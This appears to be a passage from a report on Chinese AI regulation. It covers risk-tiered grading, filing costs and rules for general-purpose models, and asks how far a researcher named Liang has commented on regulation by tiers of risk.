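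The essay on AI legislation in *Twenty-First Century* goes further and questions whether regulation should start from lists of risks. It traces many risks to a mismatch between 能, roughly the power to do things, and 智, roughly intelligence, and proposes that the law fit both to the task. The draft standard partly does this by recording the task and the system's capability before grading any risk. It is less clear how an inspector would measure the mismatch.

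Grading can also lead regulators to neglect the bottom tier, where a small risk per use can add up to a large one if a system has many users. If an app gave dangerous advice once in a million uses and people used it 200 million times a day, it would give 200 dangerous answers daily. Including scale in the grade, as Fu, Chang and Su propose, would catch the most widely used of these systems. Basic duties for every system, some of which are in the Model Law, would help with the rest.

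Universal filing gives the regulator a record of low-tier systems, but it is costly for companies. China Briefing reports more than 6,000 algorithm filings under existing rules, and says firms charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle a generative AI filing. That would be a noticeable cost for a small company with a harmless product. For the lowest tier, a simple duty to report incidents might achieve more than filings that no one has time to read.

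General-purpose models are the most difficult case. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, notes that generative systems are not tied to one application, so their risks can appear unpredictably in many settings. Zhang Linghan is the first-named drafter of the Scholars' Draft, which defines general AI partly by its "broad cognitive capabilities". The draft national standard grades applications, so the same model could be low-risk in a game and major-risk in a hospital. Grading applications is sensible for harms that come from how a model is used, but it doesn't deal with a fault in the model itself, which would appear in every product built on it.

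The EU regulates general-purpose models separately as well as grading their uses. China could do the same in an AI Law by requiring tests of the most capable models before anyone builds on them and grading products by their use. Developers of those models would face higher costs, but a hospital buying a product cannot realistically test the underlying model for every dangerous ability. Zhang Linghan notes that the 2023 measures concentrate on services and leave room for model development, so regulating models directly would be a real change in Chinese practice.

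### What Liang has said about tiers

Liang is not among the seven named drafters of the Scholars' Draft. The other two drafts came from CASS and from institutes in Zhejiang, and the standard came from TC260. There is no sign that he worked on any of these or commented on them publicly.

Liang's closest remark on regulation graded by risk dates from August 2023, when the generative AI measures took effect. He told *Science and Technology Daily* that the measures reflected a change in governance, with regulators adopting a more flexible method to deal with the unpredictable impact of powerful generative AI. For the same article, *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, Gong (2023) also interviewed Yin Ximing of Beijing Institute of Technology. Yin said that some Western countries prefer strong supervision based on clear grades of risk, while China combines grading with a registration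 system that leaves companies more freedom. The article does not include Liang's view on grading.

In Liang's 2024 interview with CGTN, only the reporter mentions the EU AI Act, while describing regulation around the world. Liang's "red line" would fit a top tier of banned or tightly licensed systems, but it would fit a few prohibitions without tiers equally well.

Liang worries about the unexplained abilities of large models, which make risk hard to grade. Grading requires an estimate of how likely harm is, and for an unexplained ability that estimate is little better than a guess. Anyone who shares his worry has reason to want rules for the models themselves, whatever their uses, or to grade them only by the severity of the possible harm. Liang did not draw either conclusion in the interview.

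The draft report from his institute and Alibaba assesses the EU Act more fully. It describes a system that combines risk categories with strict advance review of high-risk AI. According to the report, the EU loosened this system at the last moment, under pressure from France and Germany, by treating the risks of large models separately. The report presents the loosening as a success and cites the number of notable European models in 2023, but this is weak evidence because the EU only reached its compromise that December. The report also warns against regulating possible risks as though they had already occurred.

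Two Alibaba employees and two people from the institute wrote the report, and Alibaba has a commercial interest in light rules for large models. Liang was one of the report's two reviewers, but its opinions are not necessarily his. The report mentions that scholars had published two drafts of an AI law but doesn't compare their tiers.

Liang's academic books may give a clearer answer. The report's bibliography includes *人工智能治理框架与实施路径* (2023), a book on AI governance frameworks and how to carry them out, which he wrote with Xue Lan, Zhang Hui and Zeng Xiong. It also includes a 2024 article on classified regulation by Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing. Liang did not co-write that article, so its proposals are not evidence of his views.
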